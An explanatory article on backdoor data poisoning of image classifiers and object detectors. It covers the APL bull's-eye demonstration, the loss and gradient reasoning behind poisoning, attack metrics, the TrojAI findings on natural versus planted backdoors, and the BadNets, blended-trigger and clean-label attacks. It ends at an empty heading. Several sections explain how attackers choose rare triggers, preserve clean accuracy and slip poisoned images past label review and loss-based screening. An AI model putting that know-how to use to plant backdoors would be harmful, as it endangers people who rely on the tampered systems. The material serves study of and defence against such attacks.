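# Backdoor poisoning of image-classification training sets, and why poisoned models ignore context

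## A person labelled "teddy bear", and how image models learn

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters part of a machine-learning model's training data to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output when a chosen pattern (the trigger) is present and leaves it normal otherwise. In image recognition, the trigger is something visible, such as a sticker, and the changed output is usually one particular wrong label, the target class.

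In 2019 a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) trained a backdoor of this kind into a common object-detection model, a program that finds and names the objects in a picture. The trigger was a bull's-eye. The model labelled a person "teddy bear" when the bull's-eye was on them. Its output stayed correct if the bull's-eye was on any other object or wasn't in view.

Johns Hopkins APL has published little about the demonstration. In a 2020 press release, *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, the research manager Mike Wolmetz described an early proof of concept that took one researcher "a matter of hours". Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) give a fuller account in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, an article in APL's Technical Digest, but cover the demonstration in only a couple of paragraphs and a figure. They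 were interested in triggers that someone could print and carry into a real scene, since academic work at the time concentrated on patterns pasted into image files.

Neither publication gives a success rate or a poisoning rate (the share of training images the researcher altered or relabelled), and neither names the model. So nobody outside APL can tell whether the bull's-eye worked on nearly every person or only on some, or how often it misfired on other objects. Wolmetz called the backdoor "completely undetectable, for now", but the press release describes no attempt to detect it. The demonstration is good evidence that one person can quickly plant a backdoor with a physical trigger, but evidence about how reliably such backdoors work has to come from experiments with published numbers.

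Most curiously, the bull's-eye does not affect other objects. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "class-conditional" for triggers that work on only one class of object. It is the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors in finished models.

### What a classifier and a detector output

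A classifier takes in a whole image and returns one label, the name of a class from a fixed list. For a photograph of a woman in a park, it might return "person". "Label" also means the answer that a human attached to an image before training, which the model's output is supposed to match.

A detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in the image and labels each box. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced four kinds of backdoor attack on detectors, represents the correct answer for one object as five values: the class, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the box's top-left corner, and the same coordinates for its bottom-right corner. A person might appear in the training data as (person, 120, 40, 220, 240), which is a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high. The detector's output has the same form plus a confidence score between 0 and 1, and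 software that uses a detector normally discards boxes with low scores.

Both kinds of model can only output classes from their list. The APL model could not output "person wearing a bull's-eye", and "teddy bear" must already have been one of its classes.

People supply the labels. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how one of the standard datasets for detectors was built. It has 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 kinds, and took more than 70,000 hours of work, much of it by crowd workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Eight workers looked at each image to mark which kinds of object it contained, and a kind counted as present if any of the eight marked it. Eight workers then marked the individual objects. One worker traced each outline, and three to five others voted on whether the tracing was good enough. The average image has 7.7 labelled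 objects, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet, a popular dataset for classifiers.

That careful procedure guards against tired or careless workers. But a model learns what "person" means only from the labels, so training will push it towards whatever meaning they give the word.

### How training adjusts the weights

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in an image as numbers, three for each pixel of a colour picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last layer produces one score for each class. There are often millions of weights, and training adjusts them to make the scores agree with the labels.

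Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a classifier usually converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. If class *k* has the score *z<sub>k</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph of a man gets the scores 3 for person, 1 for teddy bear and 0 for dog. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

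Next comes the loss, a single number for how badly the output disagrees with the label. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose label is *y*, it is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

with the natural logarithm. If the man's photograph has the label "person", the loss is 0.17. If somebody has changed the label to "teddy bear", the loss on the same photograph, with the same scores, is 2.17.

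Backpropagation then computes how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The training program repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times.

With cross-entropy and softmax, the photograph pushes the labelled class's score up by one minus that class's probability, and pushes every other class's score down by that class's own probability. Under the label "person", it pushes the person score up by 0.16 and the teddy bear score down by 0.11. This correction is mild because the model was already nearly right. Under the label "teddy bear", it pushes the teddy bear score up by 0.89 and the person score down by 0.84. At this stage of training, the mislabelled photograph therefore has several times the influence of the correctly labelled one.

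The formula does not depend on whether the label is true or specify which pixels should justify it. If a feature of the image helps lower the loss, training will tend to strengthen the weights that respond to it, whether the feature is a human face or a printed circle.

Detectors learn in much the same way, with an extra loss term for the position of the box. The difference that matters for backdoors is that several popular detector designs, including FCOS, YOLO and DINO, score each class independently instead of using softmax (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026, *BadDet+*). Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so "teddy bear" can only gain at the expense of the other classes. With independent scores, "teddy bear" and "person" can both be high for the same box.

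### How researchers score the result

Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that a classifier labels correctly. A classifier that gets 9,300 of 10,000 such images right has a clean accuracy of 93%.

A detector can also give a box the right label but put it in the wrong place. Researchers measure placement by intersection-over-union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the 100-by-200 box from before, a prediction of the same size has an IoU of 0.67 if it is 20 pixels too far to the right, and 0.33 if it is 50 pixels too far. Lin and colleagues use the already standard rule that a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, so only the first prediction counts.

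Mean average precision (mAP) is a single score for how well a detector places and labels its boxes. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If the detector draws ten "person" boxes, eight of them correct, in images that contain sixteen people, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. Accepting boxes with lower confidence generally finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all classes. If the only classes are person, at 0.80, and teddy bear, at 0.60, the mAP is 0.70.

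An mAP figure means little without its IoU threshold. In *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on a backdoor triggered by a real mug, the same unpoisoned detector has an mAP of 72.24% at a threshold of 0.5 and 57.02% at 0.75. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, another common convention, its mAP is 53.75%. Two models' mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same threshold or range of thresholds.

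The remaining measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wants. If the bull's-eye appears on 200 people in the test images and the model labels 190 of them "teddy bear", the ASR is 95%. APL's accounts do not report an ASR.

For classifiers, ASR is easy to interpret because the model returns one label, which either is the target class or isn't. For detectors, ASR can overstate the attack's success. A detector may draw two boxes around the same object, one with the target class and one with the correct class, and the usual way of counting treats this as a success. Dunnett and colleagues measured how often this happens by training detectors on COCO with Chan and colleagues' label-changing attack, then recording both the ASR and how often the detector still reported the original class. With FCOS, the ASR was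 99.45%, but the detector still reported the original class in 75.94% of cases. With Faster R-CNN, an older design that, unlike FCOS, uses softmax, the figures were 99.48% and 44.74%. In those cases, someone in a bull's-eye shirt would get both a "teddy bear" box and a "person" box, and a car that brakes for any "person" box would still brake.

Definitions also vary between papers. *CIS-BA* (2025), whose triggers are spatial relations between two objects, measures the share of video frames with the trigger in which the detector misclassifies the person. It also measures a false trigger rate, the share of frames without a valid trigger in which the backdoor still fires. Drenkow and colleagues say the bull's-eye had no effect on other objects, which is in effect a claim that a similar rate was low, but they give no figure.

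### What the attacker wants

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), a paper on APL's tools for building backdoored models to study, gives two criteria that an attacker's finished model must meet. The model must perform as its user expects on normal inputs, and it must give the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present, at whatever success rate the attacker requires. In the measures above, that means clean accuracy (or mAP on clean images) close to an unpoisoned model's and a high ASR. *BadNets* (2017), the paper that first demonstrated such backdoors in neural networks, reports models with state-of-the-art performance on the user's own data that behave badly on inputs the attacker picks.

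The attacker obviously needs a high ASR, but also needs the model to behave normally otherwise, because people test models before they use them and would reject one that kept confusing people with toys. Its normal behaviour need not be perfect. In Dunnett and colleagues' experiments, the attack from *BadDet* lowered the mAP of FCOS on clean images from 39.2% to 36.09%. That is a real loss of about three points, but the victim has no clean version of the model to compare it with and could easily blame an unlucky training run.

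An average over all classes can also hide a drop in accuracy on one of them. Karra and colleagues' software therefore reports results on three sets of test images: all the clean images, all the triggered images, and the clean images from only the classes that carried the trigger during training. For the bull's-eye trigger, the last set would be photographs of people without the bull's-eye. A model that had become worse at recognizing people in general might still do well on average across dozens of classes, but its lower accuracy would show in this last set.

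The *Introduction* that opens TrojAI's software documentation, which also shows the teddy bear example, recommends a trigger that is rare in the model's normal surroundings and that the attacker can produce at will. A bull's-eye meets both criteria well. Few people in ordinary photographs wear one, so a buyer who tests the model on thousands of such photographs will learn its clean accuracy but almost nothing about how it responds to a bull's-eye.

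## What counts as a backdoor and what does not

A backdoor in the strict sense meets four conditions: someone plants it during training, it stays dormant while the trigger is absent, the attacker controls when the trigger appears, and the trigger is rare in normal use. APL's bull's-eye meets all four. Many other faults in image models meet only some of them, and a few are very hard to distinguish from a backdoor if you have only the finished model.

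### Testing the four parts

Poisoned images are only one way to give a model this behaviour. TrojAI's documentation also lists direct changes to the weights, and Reese and colleagues include malicious changes to the network's design. The resulting models can behave exactly like the bull's-eye model, and many researchers call them backdoored too. But these models fall outside the strict definition, because nobody could discover the tampering by searching the training set.

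Dormancy rules out a model that an attacker has trained to call everybody a teddy bear. That is sabotage, but it has no trigger.

An attacker can use a trigger that already exists in the world, as long as it appears only when the attacker wants the wrong answer. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a news item from the US intelligence research agency behind the TrojAI programme, gives the example of a model that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians, with a backdoor that makes it label anyone with a military patch a civilian. Taken literally, this trigger is too common. Soldiers in ordinary test photographs wear patches, so a tester would quickly notice the model labelling soldiers as civilians. The insignia of one small unit would be a much better trigger because it would rarely appear in test photographs.

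How rare a trigger must be depends on how the model is tested. A trigger that appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary photographs would set off the backdoor by accident about that often, but this can lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few testers would notice.

### Bad data without a trigger

TrojAI separates backdoors from poisoning that only makes a model worse, while IARPA uses "backdoor" and "data poisoning" as synonyms. The distinction is worth keeping because poisoning doesn't always give the attacker control over the model's errors. If an attacker relabels a random 30% of the people in a training set as teddy bears, the model will probably get worse at recognizing people, which will lower its clean accuracy, but the attacker can't switch the error on or off.

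Honest labelling mistakes usually have the same scattered effect. Mistakes that follow a visible pattern are harder to classify. Suppose crowd workers misread their instructions and labelled every person in a furry mascot costume "teddy bear". The model would learn to call a man in a tiger suit a teddy bear, just as if an attacker had changed the labels. The behaviour would be dormant and rare, and anyone who hired a costume could control it, so it would differ from a backdoor only in that nobody planted it.

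Reese and colleagues define a trojan, their usual word for a backdoor, solely by its behaviour, as something that causes a network to behave in a specific way when a specific trigger is present. They point out that with this definition, if a network keeps getting one class wrong, it is hard to know whether someone planted the error or the network is just badly trained. The programme's test team made its models as accurate as it could so that ordinary errors would be less likely to be mistaken for backdoors, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

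### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch requires no access to the training data. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the same classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

They made the sticker by taking finished classifiers and searching for the pixels that would raise the toaster probability in as many situations as possible:

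$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *ŷ* is the target class, and *A* pastes the patch into image *x* at location *l* after a transformation *t*, such as rotation or resizing. The average runs over many images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work against any background. The expression in brackets is the negative cross-entropy loss with "toaster" as the label. Making a patch means adjusting its pixels while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit a fixed set of images.

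A patch found by search gives the attacker less freedom than a backdoor does. APL's researcher could choose a bull's-eye because training would teach the model to respond to it. Brown and colleagues had to use the pattern their search produced, although they could steer it towards a tie-dye design with a peace sign and keep much of its effect. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well. The attacker also needs a model to search on. The team found that a patch could work on a classifier that was not used in the search, but a patch tested on a phone app only worked when it filled a large part of the picture.

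Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch a toaster and label the rest of the image as usual. But *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes a patch on a small cardboard plate that hides the person holding it from a person detector. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes person detectors as harder to fool than classifiers, but researchers are still working on patches that people can wear to avoid detection by surveillance cameras.

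### Natural backdoors

An unpoisoned model can have such weaknesses partly because training data contain accidental patterns. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. Grass would make a poor backdoor because nobody planted the association, and because grass is so common that ordinary testing should reveal the errors once the test set includes a few cows on beaches.

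Other natural backdoors are much closer to planted ones. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 image and text models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In an ordinary VGG16, a patch about 22 pixels wide, covering 0.9% of the image, caused the model to classify 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs as a single target class. The planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6% of the image.

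Tao and colleagues say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs and one trigger can make it assign most inputs to a target class without changing what a person would see in them. This definition covers both planted and natural weaknesses. A model's weakness to the toaster sticker seems to meet it too, so adversarial patches and natural backdoors differ mostly in viewpoint. The patch is the object the attacker makes, and the natural backdoor is the weakness in the model that lets the patch work.

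### The TrojAI experiments

Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. To find candidates, the test team first took each competing team's best backdoor scanner and picked out the unpoisoned models that no more than half of the scanners judged correctly. Over twelve rounds, several of which used text models, this gave 126 candidates among 1,730 unpoisoned models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% per round.

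The models suspected of containing natural backdoors tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers make a model robust by training it on deliberately altered inputs. This is at odds with the test team's reason for wanting robust models, which was to make backdoors easier to tell from adversarial examples. However, the pattern did not hold in every round. This analysis also did not check whether the suspected models contained natural backdoors, so adversarial training may simply confuse scanners.

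*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of 552 unpoisoned models from the second TrojAI round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The test team's count for that round was 2 of 72, but the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues looked at what a search for triggers finds in a model, while the test team counted only models that fooled at least half of the best scanners, some of which probably had filters against this kind of false alarm.

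A more direct experiment used classifiers of traffic signs. The test team optimized adversarial patches against both poisoned and unpoisoned models, placing them either in the background or on the sign, in three sizes and with five random starts. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of its area, like the planted triggers. The results were:

- Background patches 48 pixels wide, in images 256 pixels wide, had a consistently high ASR on all models, probably because the models treated the patch as the main sign.
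- Background patches 16 pixels wide typically had a median ASR below 20%.
- Plain black or random-noise patches in the background had no effect at any size, so what is on the patch matters.
- On poisoned models only, some of the small patches on the sign had an ASR above 80%.

Many of those highly successful patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Where the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of the rediscovered triggers resembled the originals. Once the team removed every patch that overlapped with a planted trigger, poisoned and unpoisoned models were about equally easy to fool.

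Reese and colleagues conclude that none of the remaining small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers, and that the planted ones are "effectively a different class of attack". (The printed sentence seems to be missing a "not", because read literally it applies the 80% limit to the rediscovered triggers, which contradicts the earlier results.) This is good evidence about these traffic-sign models, but the conclusion is too strong for natural backdoors in general. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 reached 93.82% while covering under 1% of the image. The traffic-sign models' defences against adversarial examples, or the use of only five attempts per kind of patch, could have kept the success rates down.

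The last experiment dealt with weaknesses that are nothing like a sticker. Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has learned that soccer fields go with schoolyards. An army could then build a soccer field on its base to get the base labelled a school. To measure such a weakness, Reese and colleagues hold the true class fixed and compare the model's error rate with and without the feature:

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z', Y=y]$$

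ACE stands for average causal effect, *M* is 1 when the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, *Y* is the true class and *Z* is the feature. If the model mislabels 40% of bases with a soccer field and 10% of bases without one, the effect is 0.30.

They tried a version of this on a model trained with a public dataset of over a million satellite images. The model's error rate on military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and pictures from the rest of the day (z-score −14.3). It was also lower in map zones 36 to 40 than elsewhere (z-score −15.5). These scores mean the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are. The method also assumes that the features are independent, but hour and map zone may not be, since many imaging satellites pass over a given place at about the same time each day. An attacker can't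 move a base to another map zone, so the map-zone weakness fails the test of control.

### Is the difference in the model, its history or someone's intent?

Two classifiers can both label a person "teddy bear" when a certain sticker is on their shirt, even if an attacker planted the weakness in one with poisoned images and someone found it in the other after ordinary training.

Liu and colleagues examine the model itself to tell backdoors from natural triggers. In one example, a patch 25 pixels wide, showing what look like a junco's eye and beak, makes an unpoisoned classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch works because it contains features that distinguish the two birds, whereas a bull's-eye has nothing to do with teddy bears. Their method finds the smallest set of neurons, the units within a layer, whose values can be swapped between two classes to swap the labels. It then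 finds the corresponding set for the trigger, and counts the trigger as natural if the two sets largely overlap. This removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

There is often a real difference in the model, but an attacker can reduce it by building the trigger from the target class's own features. An attacker can also use an adversarial pattern as the trigger, so that the poisoning strengthens a weakness the model might have had anyway. Reese and colleagues mention research that has already done this.

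The argument for defining backdoors by their history is that a planted backdoor depends on particular training images. Retraining the model without those images should remove the backdoor or make it much weaker, whereas a natural backdoor would probably come back in some form. This test works even when the trigger looks natural. However, the buyer of a model rarely has the training set, let alone the money to retrain. Retraining also can't distinguish an attack from the crowd workers' mislabelling of the mascots, because deleting the mislabelled images would remove that behaviour too.

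Intent distinguishes planted backdoors from natural ones, and it matters for blame. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should not be blamed for natural backdoors, which users can learn to tolerate, but that nobody should use a model with a planted one. Malice is still a poor test of whether something is a backdoor. APL's researcher planted one without meaning any harm, and a burglar who uses an adversarial patch has not planted one, despite meaning harm. Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted backdoors equally dangerous because attackers can exploit both.

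A backdoor is best defined mainly by how the model came to have the behaviour, with the added condition that somebody meant the model to learn it, for good or bad reasons. This definition gives the right answer for the researcher, the burglar and the crowd workers. It also requires anyone scanning a finished model to infer its history from its present behaviour. An attacker could use a patch that reliably produces one label, but the existence of such a patch is only weak evidence of tampering. A near-perfect ASR and a trigger unrelated to the target class make tampering more likely, and finding the poisoned images would be close to proof.

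False alarms will also be a bigger problem in practice than in the competition, where about half the models had backdoors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a download site have planted backdoors, and a scanner catches 9 of them but also flags 7% of the other 990, roughly the share of unpoisoned models that half the TrojAI scanners wrongly flagged. Of its 78 alarms, 69 would be false. A buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with a model would be wrong to reject all 78, but a buyer worried about people using stickers to fool the model should also examine the 69 false alarms, since some of those models may have natural backdoors.

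## How poisoned examples plant a trigger in an image classifier

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a classifier is to add training images that contain the trigger and have the wrong label. *BadNets* showed that this works on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Most later attacks are attempts to make the poisoned images harder to spot.

### Stamping and relabelling

The attacker picks a trigger, say a yellow square, and a target class. They copy some training images, paste the yellow square onto each copy, change its label to the target class and put the copies in the training set. The victim then trains on the whole set as usual.

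Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, give a formula for adding the trigger:

$$x' = \alpha t + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here *x* is the original image, *t* is the trigger, *x′* is the poisoned image and *α* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how opaque the trigger is. The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a pixel's brightness is 100 in the original image and 255 in the trigger, the result is 131 with *α* = 0.2 and 255 with *α* = 1. For an ordinary sticker, *α* is 1 where the sticker is and 0 everywhere else.

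Training then minimizes the average loss over clean and poisoned images together:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in C} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j), y_t\big)\right]$$

*C* is the set of clean images, *P* is the set of poisoned images, and *N* is the total number of images in the two sets. *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model with weights *θ*, *ℓ* is the cross-entropy loss, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct label, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the target class. The sum is split in two only for clarity. The training program computes a single average over all *N* images and has no record of which ones the attacker added.

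### An example with 10,000 images

Suppose a training set has 9,900 clean images, including 1,000 of people, and 100 poisoned images of people wearing a bull's-eye, labelled "teddy bear".

A model that ignores the bull's-eye might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on every clean image, for a loss of 0.051 each. It would treat the 100 poisoned images like any other pictures of people and give "teddy bear", their training label, a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 each. Its average loss over the 10,000 images would be 0.097, with nearly half of that coming from the poisoned images, which make up 1% of the training set.

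Another model could do the same on clean images but give "teddy bear" a probability of 0.95 whenever a person wears a bull's-eye. Its average loss would be 0.051, and its accuracy on the training set would be 100% instead of 99%. Gradient descent favours this model because its loss is lower.

A model that ignores the bull's-eye could do a little better by giving all 1,100 images of people a "teddy bear" probability of 100/1,100, or about 9%. That is the best it can do if it can't distinguish the 100 poisoned images from the 1,000 clean ones. Its average loss on these images is then 0.30, while a model that uses the bull's-eye can get close to zero.

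A large network might instead memorize the 100 poisoned images one by one. That would also lower the training loss, but the backdoor wouldn't work on anyone outside those images. The bull's-eye is usually easier to learn because it is the same in all 100 images, while the faces, clothes and backgrounds differ. It loses this advantage if the attacker makes it too faint.

The victim will see almost none of this in validation, the usual check on images held back from training. Suppose the first model labels 1,860 of 2,000 clean validation images correctly, a clean accuracy of 93%. The second model gets the same 1,860 right, because nobody in those images wears a bull's-eye. If its backdoor caused it to mislabel two of them, its clean accuracy would be 92.9%.

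### Digits

*BadNets*, a paper from New York University, first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The researchers used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. Without poisoning, it classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The researchers had checked that this corner was always dark in the clean images.

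The single-pixel trigger was tested on all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The poisoned networks misread between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean digits, about the same as the unpoisoned network's 0.5%. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.91% in every case.

They also trained a network to classify any digit with the trigger as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 7 became an 8. On images with the trigger, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. The network must still recognize the digit to do this, so its answer depends on both the trigger and the rest of the image. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to make a classifier ignore everything except the trigger. Whether it does depends partly on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples.

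Some of the filters in the first layer of the poisoned networks seemed to respond only to the trigger. The user had specified the number and size of the layers, so the attacker couldn't add extra parts to detect it. Training fitted the backdoor into the existing weights.

### Stop signs

For the next experiment, the team used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and the Faster R-CNN detector, which sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning classes. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. The team pasted the triggers onto images of stop signs, scaled them to fit the signs and changed the images' labels to "speed limit".

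| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

*BadNets* describes all three averages as comparable to the unpoisoned model's. That is fair for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb model did 12 percentage points worse on speed-limit signs, the target class. Karra and colleagues' extra test would have missed this because it uses clean images from the classes that carried the trigger. Here those were stop signs, on which the bomb model lost only 1.3 points. A buyer would have to check the target class too, but wouldn't know which class that is.

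A sticker can also cause errors in a model that has no backdoor, by covering part of the sign. The team measured this in a second attack, which used the yellow square to make the model give any wrong label. The square lowered the unpoisoned model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the poisoned model's to 1.3%, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning.

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor learned from digitally edited images can work on a real object, but one photograph of one sign is very little evidence of how often it would work from a moving car.

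In the last convolutional layer, the team found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

### Swedish signs and the 25% figure

Many developers download a trained model and retrain its last few layers for their own task, which is known as transfer learning. *BadNets* tested whether a backdoor would survive this. The experiment took a poisoned model that classified US traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean images of five classes of Swedish signs.

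The Swedish-sign classifier made from the poisoned US model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. One made from an unpoisoned US model dropped only 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger on US signs also responded to it on Swedish signs.

Both the 2017 and 2019 versions of *BadNets* claim an average accuracy drop of 25%. The detailed results show a drop that large only after the researchers strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into its neurons. When they multiplied the weights by 20, accuracy was 45.1% on signs with the trigger, about 25 points below the unpoisoned model's 70.2%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

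Someone who can only add images to a training set can't multiply the weights, so 13 points is the better estimate of the effect that survives from poisoning alone. The backdoor still makes the model wrong more often, but the attacker can no longer choose which label it produces.

### When the victim does the training

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model and hands it over, either as a hired contractor or by uploading it to a public site. The attacker can therefore change the training settings as well as the data, and a few of the digit attacks worked only after some settings were changed. These experiments don't settle whether poisoned images alone are enough to plant a backdoor when the victim trains the model.

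Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the stamping attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a standard network and ordinary training. The attack was very effective with only 75 poisoned images among 50,000. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in a face-recognition model without knowing its design or seeing any of the victim's own training images.

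### Why checking the labels is not enough

An attacker who relies on the victim to do the training risks detection, because the victim can look at the images and notice obvious errors, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit".

Tsipras and colleagues tested a simple way to find poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to compute the loss on every image in a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss, so the researchers inspected the 300 images with the highest loss and found about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

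About 80 poisoned images would remain after review, and 75 had been enough for a backdoor in the same dataset. But careful review is still an obstacle to the basic attack, because a reviewer who finds 20 mislabelled images with the same black-and-white square in the corner will know what to search for.

Human review is much less of an obstacle to attackers if the reviewer can't see anything wrong. To hide the poisoning, attackers can make the trigger faint, keep the labels correct, or leave the trigger out of the training images altogether, but these methods have other drawbacks.

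### Blended triggers

Chen and colleagues made triggers faint by using a low *α*. Working with about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, they blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a square of random coloured noise into whole images. With *α* = 0.2, the cartoon was visible as a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice.

A backdoor trained with a faint trigger may need a stronger version of that trigger to work reliably. In one test, the team trained a model with the noise blended in at *α* = 0.2. When they added the noise to new photographs at the same strength, the ASR was 53.74%. It rose to 97.43% when they added the noise at *α* = 0.5 and fell to 1.83% at *α* = 0.1. An attacker can therefore hide the trigger from the people who check the training set, but may have to show the finished model a much more obvious version, which matters only if someone is watching the camera.

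Someone standing in front of a camera also can't add a pattern that covers the whole photograph, so the team tried glasses. They blended the glasses faintly into the training images and showed them at full strength after training. Purple sunglasses worked well, but thin black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images to reach the same attack success rate, perhaps because they cover less of the face. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

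Real glasses were less reliable triggers than glasses edited into photographs. Five friends of the researchers wore real glasses and posed at five angles, and the attack worked only when the poisoned images included some real photographs. With sunglasses, the attack success rate reached 100% for two of the five people but stayed lower for the other three, even with many more poisoned images.

Blending also leaves the labels wrong, since each poisoned photograph shows one person but has another person's name. A reviewer who knows neither person may miss the error, but most people would notice if a picture of a frog were labelled "truck".

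*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, points out two more drawbacks. The attacker loses the freedom to choose any trigger, which is one of the main attractions of a backdoor. An invisible trigger also resembles added noise, so methods that remove noise from images may remove the trigger too, though the review does not test this.

### Correct labels

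In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "bird", every poisoned image shows a bird and has the label "bird".

Simply stamping a trigger on pictures of birds works badly. The model can recognize the bird without the trigger, so it learns the trigger only weakly. Under the cross-entropy rule from earlier, an image that already gets a "bird" probability of 0.95 pushes the bird score up by only 0.05. Even when Tsipras and colleagues stamped a quarter of the target class's training images, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

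To solve this, they made the bird harder for a model to recognize while keeping it recognizable to a person. They tried two methods. One used an image-generating network to shift the picture slightly towards another class. The other made small pixel changes chosen to cause errors in a separate classifier, as in an adversarial example. They then added the trigger, which became the easiest clue to the label. The second method worked better. With 75 poisoned images, it achieved an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

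The team also checked whether the model relied on the trigger. During training, its loss was low on the poisoned images but stayed high on the same images with the trigger removed. The model had learned to label these birds from the trigger, so it had learned little from the birds themselves. In an extreme version, the team poisoned every training image of the target class, and the model then failed on clean images of that class. An attacker would want to avoid this failure because any ordinary test would reveal it.

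Correct labels make the attack less efficient and more fragile:

- Stronger changes to the images raised the ASR but also made the labels look less plausible.
- With a fainter trigger, 75 poisoned images no longer worked, although 300 did.
- Random flipping and cropping of training images, a routine way to improve accuracy, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Repeating it in all four corners solved this, but gives a reviewer more to notice.
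- The main tests assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network design and training method. The attack was weaker when the attacker had to prepare the images with a different design and dataset.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

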